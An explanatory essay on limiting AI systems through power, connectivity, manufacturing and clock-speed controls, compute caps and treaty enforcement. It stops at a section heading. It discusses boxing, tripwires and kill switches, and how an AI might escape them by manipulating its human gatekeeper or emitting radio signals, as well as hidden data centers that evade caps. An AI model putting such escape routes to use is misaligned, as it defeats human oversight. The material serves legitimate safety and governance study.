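# Restricting power supply, connectivity, manufacturing access and clock speed as limits on AI systems

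## What it means to limit an AI's physical resources

An AI system is a computer program, so it runs only on physical machines. Those machines need chips, electricity and network links, and a handful of companies own the factories that make their most advanced parts. People can ration or cut off access to any of these. Researchers class proposals to do so as capability control, which means limiting what an AI system can do, as opposed to shaping what it tries to do. The proposals range from capping the speed of a single chip to installing a switch that would cut power to a whole data center. They aim to let people keep some control over a system that turns out to behave wrongly, and to avoid a loss of control, in which people can no longer constrain or stop an AI system that acts on its own.

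### What an AI system runs on

Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for multiplying and adding them to turn an input into an output. In training, a developer's computers run enormous amounts of text, images or other data through the network and adjust the weights after each batch to improve the outputs. Inference is the use of the finished model. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word. It usually writes them one at a time because each new token depends on the ones before it.

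Compute is the computing power used for training or inference. It is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. The forum post *analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* cites estimates from researcher Ajeya Cotra's "Biological Anchors" framework that a human-level AI would take roughly 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run.

On those figures, a developer that wants to finish training in 100 days, or 8.6 million seconds, needs chips that deliver 10^30 ÷ (8.6 × 10^6), or about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP/s. Once training ends, the same chips could run more than a billion copies of the model at once (1.2 × 10^23 ÷ 10^14). The estimate is old and the true numbers may be far from it, but training does take vastly more hardware than running one copy. A hardware limit that prevents someone from training such a system might therefore not prevent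 them from running one.

The hardware is mostly AI chips, processors that do many multiplications at once. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best known. One Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs up to about 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision common in AI work and draws up to 700 watts. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centers, large buildings with their own cooling, internal networks and heavy power connections. A hundred thousand H100s at full load draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling.

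An AI model is a file. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, which a link carrying one gigabit per second can transfer in about 27 minutes. Copying it costs almost nothing, and nobody can recall a copy. But running the model also requires suitable chips. To generate each token, they must perform about two operations per weight, or some 200 billion FLOP for this model, while holding the weights in fast memory. The basic reason to look for limits in the hardware is that chips and power connections can't spread in minutes, as the model can.

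### Four limits

Four physical limits come up repeatedly: restrictions on power supply, connectivity, manufacturing access and clock speed. Each can apply all the time, as a standing limit, or only once something has gone wrong, as an emergency stop.

| Limit | What it takes away | As a standing limit | As an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Running at all | A cap on the electricity a site may draw | Opening the breakers |
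| Connectivity | Reach into other computers, and copying | No outside link, or approved traffic only | Pulling the network cables |
| Manufacturing access | More hardware, and effects in the physical world | Human approval of every order to a factory or laboratory | Halting production and deliveries |
| Clock speed | Pace | A fixed low speed for the chips | Throttling the chips |

Clock speed needs a little explanation. A chip works in cycles, and its clock speed is the number of cycles it runs through per second, which bounds how fast it can do each step. The total rate of a group of chips is then

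FLOP/s = number of chips × operations per cycle × cycles per second.

An H100 does around half a million operations per cycle and runs at a bit under two billion cycles per second, which gives the 10^15 above. Cutting the clock to a tenth reduces this to 10^14. The owner can restore the total by buying nine more chips, but restoring the speed is harder because a language model can't start on a token before it has finished the last one. Splitting each step across more chips recovers only some of the lost time. A clock limit therefore still slows down someone with plenty of hardware, whereas a power cap mainly limits how much hardware can run.

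The limits also depend on each other. Cutting power to one building does little if the system's weights have already been copied elsewhere, so the power limit depends on the connectivity limit. A cap on today's chips becomes less effective if the system, or people working for it, can get more chips made.

A standing limit reduces performance all the time, but it works even if nobody notices anything wrong. An emergency stop, often called a kill switch (a name given to several legislative proposals in 2026), has almost no effect on performance until someone uses it. It works only if someone notices the problem in time and has the authority to act, and if the switch still works. The two measures work well together because a slower system gives its overseers more time to notice a problem.

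### Boxing and stunting

The best-known classification of such measures comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is about the risks from an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all kinds of thinking. According to John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the ninth chapter divides the possible safeguards into capability control, which means limiting what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which means giving it goals that serve human interests. Bostrom holds that developers would have to put either kind in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it might have too great an advantage for anyone to constrain it.

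Capability control has four branches: boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires. Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating. Tripwires are tests and detectors that trigger a shutdown if, for example, the AI attempts a radio transmission or improves suspiciously fast at a skill. Boxing and stunting are the most relevant to physical limits.

Boxing restricts an AI's contact with the world. Physical boxing seals the AI in an installation with no robot arms or other devices except the few its operators chose. Less obviously, the AI might still produce radio signals by shuffling electrons around inside its own processors, so the installation may need a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. Informational boxing restricts what flows in and out, at the extreme to typed questions and "yes" or "no" answers. Bostrom is skeptical of informational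 boxing, mainly because a person has to read the answers, and a clever AI could manipulate that person into letting it out. Boxing also makes the AI less useful, which sponsors may not accept.

Stunting limits the AI's own abilities. Danaher's examples are slow hardware, less memory and a restricted range of data. Bostrom objects that a system stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software, while one stunted too little may overcome the handicap. Restricting data may also fail because a superintelligent AI might infer a good deal about other fields from facts that look narrow to a person, such as those about peptide chemistry, or work things out without any data.

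In these terms, a connectivity limit is boxing, and a low clock speed or a tight power cap is stunting. An emergency stop is the response that a tripwire triggers. Limits on manufacturing access are harder to classify. Keeping an AI away from a laboratory's machines is boxing, while keeping it from getting more chips is closer to stunting.

An online reading group on the book discussed the dilemma in a week whose notes are titled *Superintelligence 13*. The organizer asked whether it helps or hurts that an AI has many separate abilities. One participant compared drugs with strokes. A stroke knocks out particular parts of the brain, and the rest may find a way around the damage. A sedative slows the signals between all the parts and reliably works on the whole. The participant concluded that an AI should have slow communication between its components, and that people should be able to shut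 it down as a whole. The analogy isn't evidence and doesn't show where to set limits, but it does favor blunt limits on speed and power over attempts to remove single skills.

Bostrom treats capability control as a supplement to giving an AI the right goals. The reading group's organizer goes further in the notes, writing that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, and that somebody less careful can then overtake the controlled AI with an uncontrolled one. On this view, physical limits, like a slowdown in AI research, are helpful while people look for something better. The notes add that this may be too pessimistic, since a constrained AI might still do enough useful work to help bring about a more stable situation. They also quote a reviewer, Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom's book gave too little attention to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down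 the power station.

### A design with every limit at once

A much more concrete version of Bostrom's abstract categories appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (19 June 2022), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged readers to list principles of corrigibility, roughly the properties that make an AI accept correction and shutdown. He wanted principles for an AI that carries out one bounded task without destroying the world. Most replies dealt with the inner workings of such an AI, such as limited ambitions, uncertainty about its task, and reasoning that people can follow.

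One commenter in the *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* thread doubted that "aligning" an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with broad abilities at or above the human level) makes sense at all, and proposed treating the AGI as an adversary and putting the safeguards outside it. The commenter modeled this on safety engineering, where designers assume that any component may fail and build the rest of the system to survive the failure.

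In this design, the AGI runs on special hardware with wide, heavily parallel processors at a low clock rate. Its code is stored in read-only memory, which engineers can write to only with an external tool, and the hardware raises an error if the AGI tries to read it. The AGI therefore can't inspect or change its own code. It has working memory but no permanent storage, so when the power goes off it loses everything it has learned since it was switched on. The commenter would deliberately give up performance. Even if the system could run at 1,000 times human speed, its owners could choose a clock rate so low that it thinks in "glacial time relative to human perception".

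All network traffic, incoming and outgoing, passes through a custom switch, a simple device with no AI in it. The switch holds each packet of data until people approve it, and drops the packet if no approval comes. The switch encrypts approved data before sending it to the AGI's circuit board, where a device separate from the AGI's processors discards anything that doesn't decrypt properly. The same device encrypts outgoing data, which is unreadable without the approved switch at the other end. There is no Wi-Fi. If the AGI is working on a problem in car production, for example, the operators give it a batch of relevant material, and it has to ask for anything more.

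Literal packet-by-packet approval would be hard to carry out. The commenter assumes gigabit links, and one such link can carry about 80,000 full-size packets per second. Either traffic must be slowed until people can read it, or a program must approve the packets, and the restriction then depends on the program's rules. The commenter openly accepts the slowness and says it is intended.

Staff can cut the AGI's power with physical switches at several places on the line, or with remote controls that set off small explosive charges and make the cut irreversible. After any unexpected reset, the power stays off until a person restores it by hand. The AGI's supply is separate from the rest of the building's, so nobody has to switch the AGI back on to get the lights working. Simple watchdog circuits cut the power automatically if the AGI starts to babble, keeps asking for information after refusals,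 or draws power in odd patterns, or if a monitoring device fails to report. The operators also reset the machine after every task, and because it has no permanent storage, each reset wipes whatever the AGI might have been preparing.

Lastly, the commenter would keep factories off the internet and out of remote control. The commenter notes that few factories could build arbitrary products, so an AGI that took over a Ford plant could at first make only Fords. If the AGI proposes a highly efficient factory that it would run itself, the commenter thinks people should decline, ask for the drawings and build the product by conventional means. They should also reject any plan they can't understand, and prefer a conventional solution that is 70% efficient to nanobots that promise 99.99%.

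In this approach, unlike in most discussions of boxing, no single barrier has to be perfect. The slow clock gives the watchdogs time to respond, and the lack of storage makes a power cut final. Engineers could build each layer with known methods, though it is uncertain whether the layers would hold against a superintelligence.

The design depends on what the commenter calls its key assumption, that an AGI could not run on general-purpose hardware. If that is right, theft would hardly matter, because a stolen copy would have nowhere to run, and governments could regulate the machines the way they regulate missile components. As evidence, the commenter cites the industry's growing investment in specialized chips such as Google's TPUs. If the assumption is wrong, the commenter concedes, people could run an AGI at home on a ten-year-old laptop.

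Others think that world, or one close to it, is the likely one. *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* estimates that a current high-end personal computer, or a lesser one, could probably run an AGI, and it reports the same estimate from Yudkowsky and the researcher Steve Byrnes. These estimates have not been demonstrated, but Cotra's figure of 10^14 FLOP/s also suggests that such hardware could be fast enough. That figure is a tenth of what one H100 delivers, and a high-end gaming card's arithmetic speed exceeds it. Memory is a tighter constraint, because the 200-gigabyte model described earlier would not fit on such a card or in an ordinary laptop.

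The leading AI systems of 2026 fall between the two pictures. They are too big to run at home, but they run on data-center chips that companies sell on the open market and rent out by the hour. Someone who stole the weights of such a system would need a few rented servers to run it, which are already far easier to get than the spacecraft-grade hardware the commenter had in mind.

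## How little computing power would be safe

To cap compute, a government would have to pick an AI ability it wants nobody to build, estimate how much compute that ability takes, and set the limit below the estimate. The margin has to cover mistakes in the estimate, improvements in software, and people who join many small machines into one large one. The government also has to decide what to count, such as the total FLOP that go into a model, the FLOP/s of a machine, its memory, or the number of chips in one place.

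The estimate of how much computing power is safe is by far the weakest part of this approach. Nobody has a superintelligence to measure, so researchers work from human brains or existing models, and their answers differ enormously. Cotra's figure for training a human-level AI was 10^30 FLOP. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts everything a human brain computes over a lifetime of learning at 10^24 FLOP, a million times less. The two figures could both be right, because Cotra's is a forecast for neural networks, which seem to learn less from each operation than people do, while the brain figure describes a learner that already exists. A safe cap depends on how close software can get to the brain's efficiency, or how far it can exceed it, which nobody knows.

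### From a Commodore 64 to a supercomputer

*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, makes an unusually direct attempt to find a safe level of computing power. The essayist starts from nuclear criticality safety, which engineers use to work out how much uranium they can put together before a chain reaction starts. AI has no equivalent. Ideally, a function would take a computer's architecture, speed, memory and running time and return whether a program could grow into an uncontrollable AGI on it. No theory supplies such a function, so the essayist narrows the range from above and below, using five machines as reference points.

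| Machine | Speed (FLOP/s) | Memory | The essayist's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 | 25 thousand | 64 KiB | Almost certainly safe on its own |
| Cray-1 | 160 million | 8 MiB | Probably safe from accidental AGI |
| Raspberry Pi 4B | 13.5 billion | 4 GiB | Unknown; thousands together are probably dangerous |
| IBM Watson | 80 trillion | 16 TiB | Probably dangerous |
| Top-10 supercomputer of 2023 | 60 quadrillion | 1,000 TiB | Almost certainly dangerous |

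The argument that the least powerful computers would be safe is about memory. An AI could get out of its machine by manipulating people, the physical environment or other computers. Manipulating people probably takes fluent language, and manipulating the environment takes some ability to simulate it. A Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, has 65,536 bytes of memory for everything. One list of 10,000 English words takes 75,880 bytes, without definitions. For simulation, the essayist imagines storing a block of 10 × 10 × 10 molecules before and after a change, with nine four-byte numbers for each molecule. That takes 1,000 × 9 × 4 × 2 = 72,000 bytes, which is also more than the machine has.

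This is a decent argument but not a proof. The word list would fit if it were compressed, and a cruder simulation might still be useful. The argument also leaves out other computers. Viruses have spread between machines for decades, and they don't need to process language or simulate physics. The essayist seems aware of this, since the conclusion applies only to a single machine without a network, preferably inside a Faraday cage.

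The argument that a Cray-1, a supercomputer from the 1970s, would be safe rests on experience. People have had machines of that power for about half a century, ordinary desktops reached it in the late 1990s, and nobody has made an AGI on one. A fruit fly's brain has comparable resources and no general intelligence. But programmers in 1999 didn't know how to build today's language models, so their failure is weak evidence of what better software could do. The essay's footnotes cite a guess by Yudkowsky that a home computer from 1995 might be enough for human-level AI, or even a 286 (a processor from 1982) if a superintelligence wrote the program.

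For the highest level of computing power, the essayist uses the inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimate that a brain performs 20 quadrillion FLOP/s (100 trillion connections × 200 calculations per second). On that estimate, a machine three times as fast, running more efficient algorithms, could be far more intelligent than a person. Cotra's figure for running a human-level AI is 200 times lower than Kurzweil's, which would make this level dangerous by a wide margin.

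The case against Watson, the IBM machine that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, understates how much computing it took to train Google's LaMDA chatbot. The essayist writes that Google trained LaMDA at 123 trillion FLOP/s for 57.7 days, so Watson could have done the same job in under a year. But 123 trillion FLOP/s is the peak speed of one chip, and Google used 1,024. The real total was about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which would have taken Watson some 140 years. The ladder also confuses the computing power needed to train a model with that needed to run one. Watson's memory could easily have held the finished LaMDA, so it might have run such a model well enough.

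The surely dangerous machine has 2.4 trillion times the computing power of the surely safe one (60 quadrillion ÷ 25 thousand). The essayist concedes that this safety margin is excessive but doesn't know how to reduce it. One suggestion is to find the weakest machine that can play chess or Go at an expert level. Another is to test how much computing it takes to design a self-copying machine in an unfamiliar cellular automaton, a grid world that runs on simple rules. Both experiments are safe and doable, but it isn't clear how to derive a limit for general intelligence from them.

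Because computers can be clustered, a limit on single machines has to be well below the dangerous level. About 6,000 Raspberry Pis together match Watson's arithmetic speed, and the essayist guesses that the limit should be lower by a factor of a thousand or more. Even that factor looks low for machines with fast links. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the largest known data center at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. The essayist wants supercomputers substantially weaker than Watson and desktops substantially weaker than a Raspberry Pi 4B, which would outlaw nearly every laptop and phone in use. The essayist calls this a hard choice, but would accept a 512-kilobyte computer with a modem if that removed the risk.

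### What small machines can do in 2026

In April 2026 the hobbyist project Soul Player C64 put a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on an unmodified Commodore 64. AIToolly (2026) reported that it has about 25,000 one-byte weights and takes around 60 seconds per token, so a hundred-token reply takes about an hour and forty minutes. A commenter in adunk's *Soul Player C64* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, quoted the project's warning that it "will produce broken sentences". The essayist's verdict on the Commodore 64 looks right.

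The Raspberry Pi is harder to call safe. A model with a billion weights, which is enough to write fluent English, needs about two billion operations per token. A Pi 4B could therefore write at most six or seven tokens per second, and fewer in practice because fetching the weights from memory takes time. By the essayist's own language test, the Pi is not safe, although nobody has shown that it can run anything dangerous.

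Graphics cards for gamers are now about as fast as Watson. The essayist gives 73 trillion FLOP/s and 24 GB of memory for Nvidia's RTX 4090. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. They took about the same compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. At half a byte each, its 20 billion weights take up 10 GB and fit on the RTX 4090. GPT-3's 175 billion weights, at the usual two bytes each, would take 350 GB.

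People at home run models that beat the best ones from 2020, on hardware that the essay puts in its "probably dangerous" class, and no catastrophe has followed. This is evidence against the verdict on Watson, but only for the software that exists so far. Training is much harder to do at home. An RTX 4090 running at full speed for a year performs 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of what training LaMDA took. A cap on total training compute could therefore leave home computers unrestricted, which helps explain why most serious proposals use one.

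### The caps that people have proposed

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them would forbid training above a set amount of total compute, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, proposes a hard limit at the high end, 10^27 FLOP, in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The limit covers all the compute that goes into any output of an AI model, including both training and operation. He also proposes a separate cap on speed and would require companies to report totals above 10^25 FLOP. He says he chose 10^27 because no AI system at the time had used that much compute in training, and because people could raise or lower the limit as they learned how ability scales with compute. Aguirre acknowledges that compute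 is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He expects the cap to stop a runaway to superintelligence, but thinks that unless it is quite low, it probably won't stop a human-level AGI from doing serious damage. He relies on legal liability and licensing to address that risk.

The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so a limit set just above the largest models of early 2025 would be well below the largest of late 2026. If each H100 delivers about 10^15 FLOP/s in practice, today's largest data center could perform 10^27 FLOP in eight days.

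Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a limit a thousand times lower in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want the United States and China to lead a coalition that delays superintelligence, possibly for decades. They give reasons for each of the four numbers in their draft treaty.

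| What the treaty limits | Level | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model: forbidden | Above 10^24 FLOP | Slightly below the scale of models near the state of the art in August 2025 (DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10^24), and below where they expect danger with current software |
| Further training of an existing model: forbidden | Above 10^23 FLOP | 50 to 100 models already exceed 10^24. Many are public, so nobody can stop people running them, but a limit can stop large modifications |
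| Training under inspection | Above 10^22 FLOP | Takes 16 H100s about a week, so hobbyists won't cross it by accident; models of this scale have appeared innocuous |
| Chips outside monitored sites | At most 16 H100-equivalents, or 1,280 GB of accelerator memory | Cost about $500,000 in 2025, so individuals rarely own more |

The last two rows are related. Scher and colleagues assume that chips work with 8-bit numbers and reach half their peak speed, which gives the 10^15 FLOP/s per H100 used above. At that rate, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. Anyone who stays under the cluster limit would therefore have to train illegally for two years to break the training ban. The memory limit is meant to make it harder to spread one training run over many small clusters. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a task over a network, or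 have links between machines above 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than home internet.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than its training compute, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. They describe their compute limits as a cautious starting point. A technical body could change the limits, and in an emergency its director could change them immediately for 30 days.

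The low cap is hard to enforce because small sites are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, mostly by their cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and a hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container. The treaty's assumptions about speed are enough to calculate how long a site of each size would take to break the rules.

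| Hidden site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 H100s | 4 months | 320 years |

A cap of 10^27 is fairly easy to police but may be too high to be safe. Lowering it to 10^24 would be safer, but someone could break that cap between inspections with hardware that fits in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open analysis that sampled few small sites, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. Deliberate hiding would make detection harder, however, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They count 20.2 million AI chips in the world and expect about a million would remain unaccounted for after a serious search.

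The other big objection is that a training cap misses what happens afterwards. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the compute thresholds in existing rules and finds none that places an obligation on inference. Yet developers can raise a finished model's abilities by letting it compute for longer on each question, and they can start from somebody else's model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning, a short further round of training, typically takes under 1% of the compute used in the original training. For DeepSeek-V3 that would be 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the draft treaty would inspect but allow. The same paper quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Aguirre's cap does better here because it counts operation as well as training. Scher and colleagues deliberately leave inference unrestricted,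 on the assumption that the models that existed when they wrote were safe to run, and they say this would no longer work once somebody had trained a dangerous one.

### How software progress erodes a cap

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a fixed cap of C lets people do after t years what would have taken C × r^t at the start. With r = 3, the cap is effectively 3^4 = 81 times looser after four years. To stay as strict as it was at the start, the treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP would by then have to drop to about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, close to the level where inspections begin today.

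Everything depends on r, and small differences matter a great deal.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a fixed cap allows after four years | Years until a thousandfold safety margin is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 16 times as much | 10 |
| 3-fold | 81 times | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | 10,000 times | 3 |
| 50-fold | 6.25 million times | 1.8 |

For some time, the standard estimate was that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. This comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, which is a factor of 2.7 a year, with a 95% interval from about 1.8 to 6.3. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a similar rate using prices. The cost of running a model at a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year,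 or about threefold after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a range of two- to sixfold a year.

More recent estimates are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fitted trends to the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year by the median estimate and 60-fold by a weighted average. The paper forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. In February 2026 Anson Ho, who led the older 2024 study, gave a best guess of about tenfold a year in Epoch AI's newsletter, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. That is probably the best single estimate, and it makes the threefold example look optimistic. At that rate, a cap with a thousandfold margin would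 last three years.

Part of the increase comes from counting more stages of training. The older study covered only pretraining, the first and largest stage, while the newer figures include later stages, such as teaching a model to reason at length. Better data also matters a lot. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. A cap wouldn't end distillation, because large models from before the cap could still serve as teachers, but it would stop the supply of better ones.

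A cap may also slow the erosion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more at larger scale. In the paper's experiments, modern transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If gains like these come from ever larger training runs, banning larger runs would also prevent much of the progress.

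I wouldn't lean on this too hard, and Ho doesn't either.

The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates to 10^23. Ho also points out that models improved a good deal in the year before his post without much growth in training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers might respond to a lasting compute limit by developing algorithms that make ever better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

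Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research too. They worry that steady yearly reductions in the compute needed would eventually make home computers dangerous, and they worry even more about sudden jumps. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the old rate, and another jump like that might come with no warning. A different approach to AI could need far less compute than neural networks do. The proposed restrictions, which include interviews of researchers and a list of approved training methods, would be very intrusive, but a fixed cap on compute won't last without something like them.

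Nobody knows how efficient AI software could become. Davidson and colleagues guess that it could become 10^4 to 10^12 times as efficient as human learning, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution is a blind search. Training a human-level AI would then take between 10^12 and 10^20 FLOP, and a single H100 can perform 10^20 FLOP in a little over a day. They present this as a rough research note, and the estimate spans eight orders of magnitude. But if even its cautious end is right, no cap that leaves ordinary computers legal would stay safe forever.

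### How better chips erode it

Hardware progress makes a given number of FLOP cheaper and easier to hide, but it doesn't change how much they can do. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year. After four years at that pace, the 16 H100-equivalents that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $100,000, and many more people could afford them.

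*From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies annual gains of 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from higher spending and threefold from software to get a total of about tenfold a year. Developers who obey a cap on total FLOP gain only from software, while people who cheat also gain from better hardware.

Energy efficiency matters most for hiding a data center, because power use and cooling make it detectable. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that current chip technology could become about 200 times more energy-efficient. A site that now draws 10 megawatts could then do the same work on 50 kilowatts, which is half of what the container with 100 H100s needs today and too little for satellites to detect.

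Landauer's limit is further off. It is a law of physics that sets the least energy needed to erase one bit of information, and it allows at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. At roughly 10 erasures per operation on 8-bit numbers, this gives 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, compared with about 10^13 on today's chips. Efficiency could then improve by a factor of 3 million, and the 10-megawatt site would run on about 3 watts. No known technology comes close to this limit, though reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in theory go beyond it. Physical limits therefore won't stop efficiency gains from weakening a power-based cap any time soon.

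### How long governments could still act

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper from August, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. It assumes a regime much like the draft treaty and describes 15 ways that regime could become unworkable, sorted by how easily each could be reversed. Companies' political influence and tampering with chip monitors are reversible, while losing track of chips is difficult to reverse. Creating a dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse. So is software progress, because nobody can make researchers forget a better method.

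Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. Barnett puts the size of the top open models at about 1 terabyte. The draft treaty allows 1,280 gigabytes of memory in an unmonitored cluster, so the largest public models would just about fit. If a future model of that size turned out to be dangerous, thousands of people could run it without breaking the cluster limit. Deleting the model wouldn't resolve the problem, because training leaves copies on many machines and no known method can prove to a rival government that all of them are gone.

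Barnett doesn't put a date on any of this and argues that nobody can, because there is no visible point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. He recommends acting early, with measures that cost little now: tracking chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated among a few manufacturers, developing ways to monitor chips, and requiring companies to report what their models can do. This is reasonable advice if the risk is as large as MIRI believes. Someone who thinks the risk is small could fairly answer that the same reasoning would justify acting early against almost anything.

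An agreement could also weaken while everyone obeys it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. Both stop training stronger models, but their data centers keep growing, with compute doubling every six months. If the rival secretly resumes training, it needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years. Each side then has less time to notice and respond, so it has to spend more on monitoring. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and if the cost doubles, the agreement never starts. The inputs are illustrative assumptions, so the exact months mean little, but it is plausible that a cap on training runs gets weaker if the stock of chips keeps growing.

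## Limiting how fast an AI system runs

Most caps on training compute let the owner of a finished model run it as fast as the hardware allows. A speed limit would prevent that. The main reason to want one is that people struggle to supervise something that thinks much faster than they do. But an AI system has several speeds, and limiting one can leave the others unchanged or even increase them.

### What a speed limit could apply to

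A government or an operator could cap the clock speed of each chip, the FLOP/s of the whole system, the tokens per second that one copy of the model writes (one stream), or the number of copies. A simple equation links the last three:

system FLOP/s = copies × tokens per second per copy × FLOP per token.

If a model needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token and its owner may use 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, the output of two H100s, the system can write at most 10,000 tokens per second. A cap on total computation would allow the owner to run either 1,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each or 100 copies at 100 tokens per second each. A cap on each copy's speed would rule out the fast copies but allow any number of slow ones.

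How much this matters depends on the work. Searching a million files for a security flaw splits easily, so a thousand slow copies finish as soon as one copy that is a thousand times faster. Debugging a program is more serial, because the next test depends on how the last one came out. Most jobs are a mixture. Amdahl's law, a standard rule in computer engineering, gives the time for a job whose serial share is s when n workers do the rest:

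time = time on one worker × (s + (1 − s) ÷ n).

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, 10 of them serial. At a tenth of the clock speed, it takes 1,000 hours. Ten times as many chips cut the parallel part from 900 hours to 90, but the serial part still takes 100, for a total of 190 hours. Even with unlimited chips, the job takes 100 hours, the same as before the slowdown. At full clock speed, unlimited chips could have finished it in 10 hours.

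### More computation from slower chips

A chip uses energy each time its transistors switch. The power this takes, called dynamic power, is roughly

power = C × V² × f,

where C is the capacitance of the circuits (how much charge they move for each volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. A lower clock saves power in two ways. The transistors switch less often, and because they have more time for each switch, they also work at a lower voltage.

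If an owner halves the clock and can then lower the voltage by 20%, dynamic power falls to 0.8² × 0.5 = 0.32 of its original level. If we treat all of an H100's 700 watts as dynamic power, the chip would then draw 224 watts. A site with 7 megawatts for its chips could run 31,250 of them instead of 10,000. Each chip would do half as much work, but the site's total computation would be 1.56 times the original. *GreenLLM* (Liu, Zapater and colleagues, 2025) uses a steeper rule of thumb in which voltage falls in proportion to the clock, so power varies with f³. Halving the clock then cuts power to an eighth, and the same 7 megawatts give four times the original computation.

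Real chips gain less, because part of their power doesn't depend on the clock. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, ran language models on an Nvidia H200, a relative of the H100 with more and faster memory. While the chip generated text, cutting its clock fivefold reduced its total power only about 1.5-fold. In the example, the gain from halving the clock disappears once fixed power passes about 26% of a chip's total. At 30%, halving the clock reduces the chip's power to 52% of its original level, and the site does about 5% less arithmetic than before.

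The owner also has to buy the extra chips. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100, another 21,250 would cost about $660 million. A clock cap therefore limits an owner who is short of chips much more than one who is short of electricity. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes power supply as a growing constraint on AI data centers. For an owner short of electricity, a clock cap alone could leave total capacity higher than before. A regulator who wants to prevent this also has to cap the number of chips or the total FLOP/s.

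### Why text generation slows less than the clock

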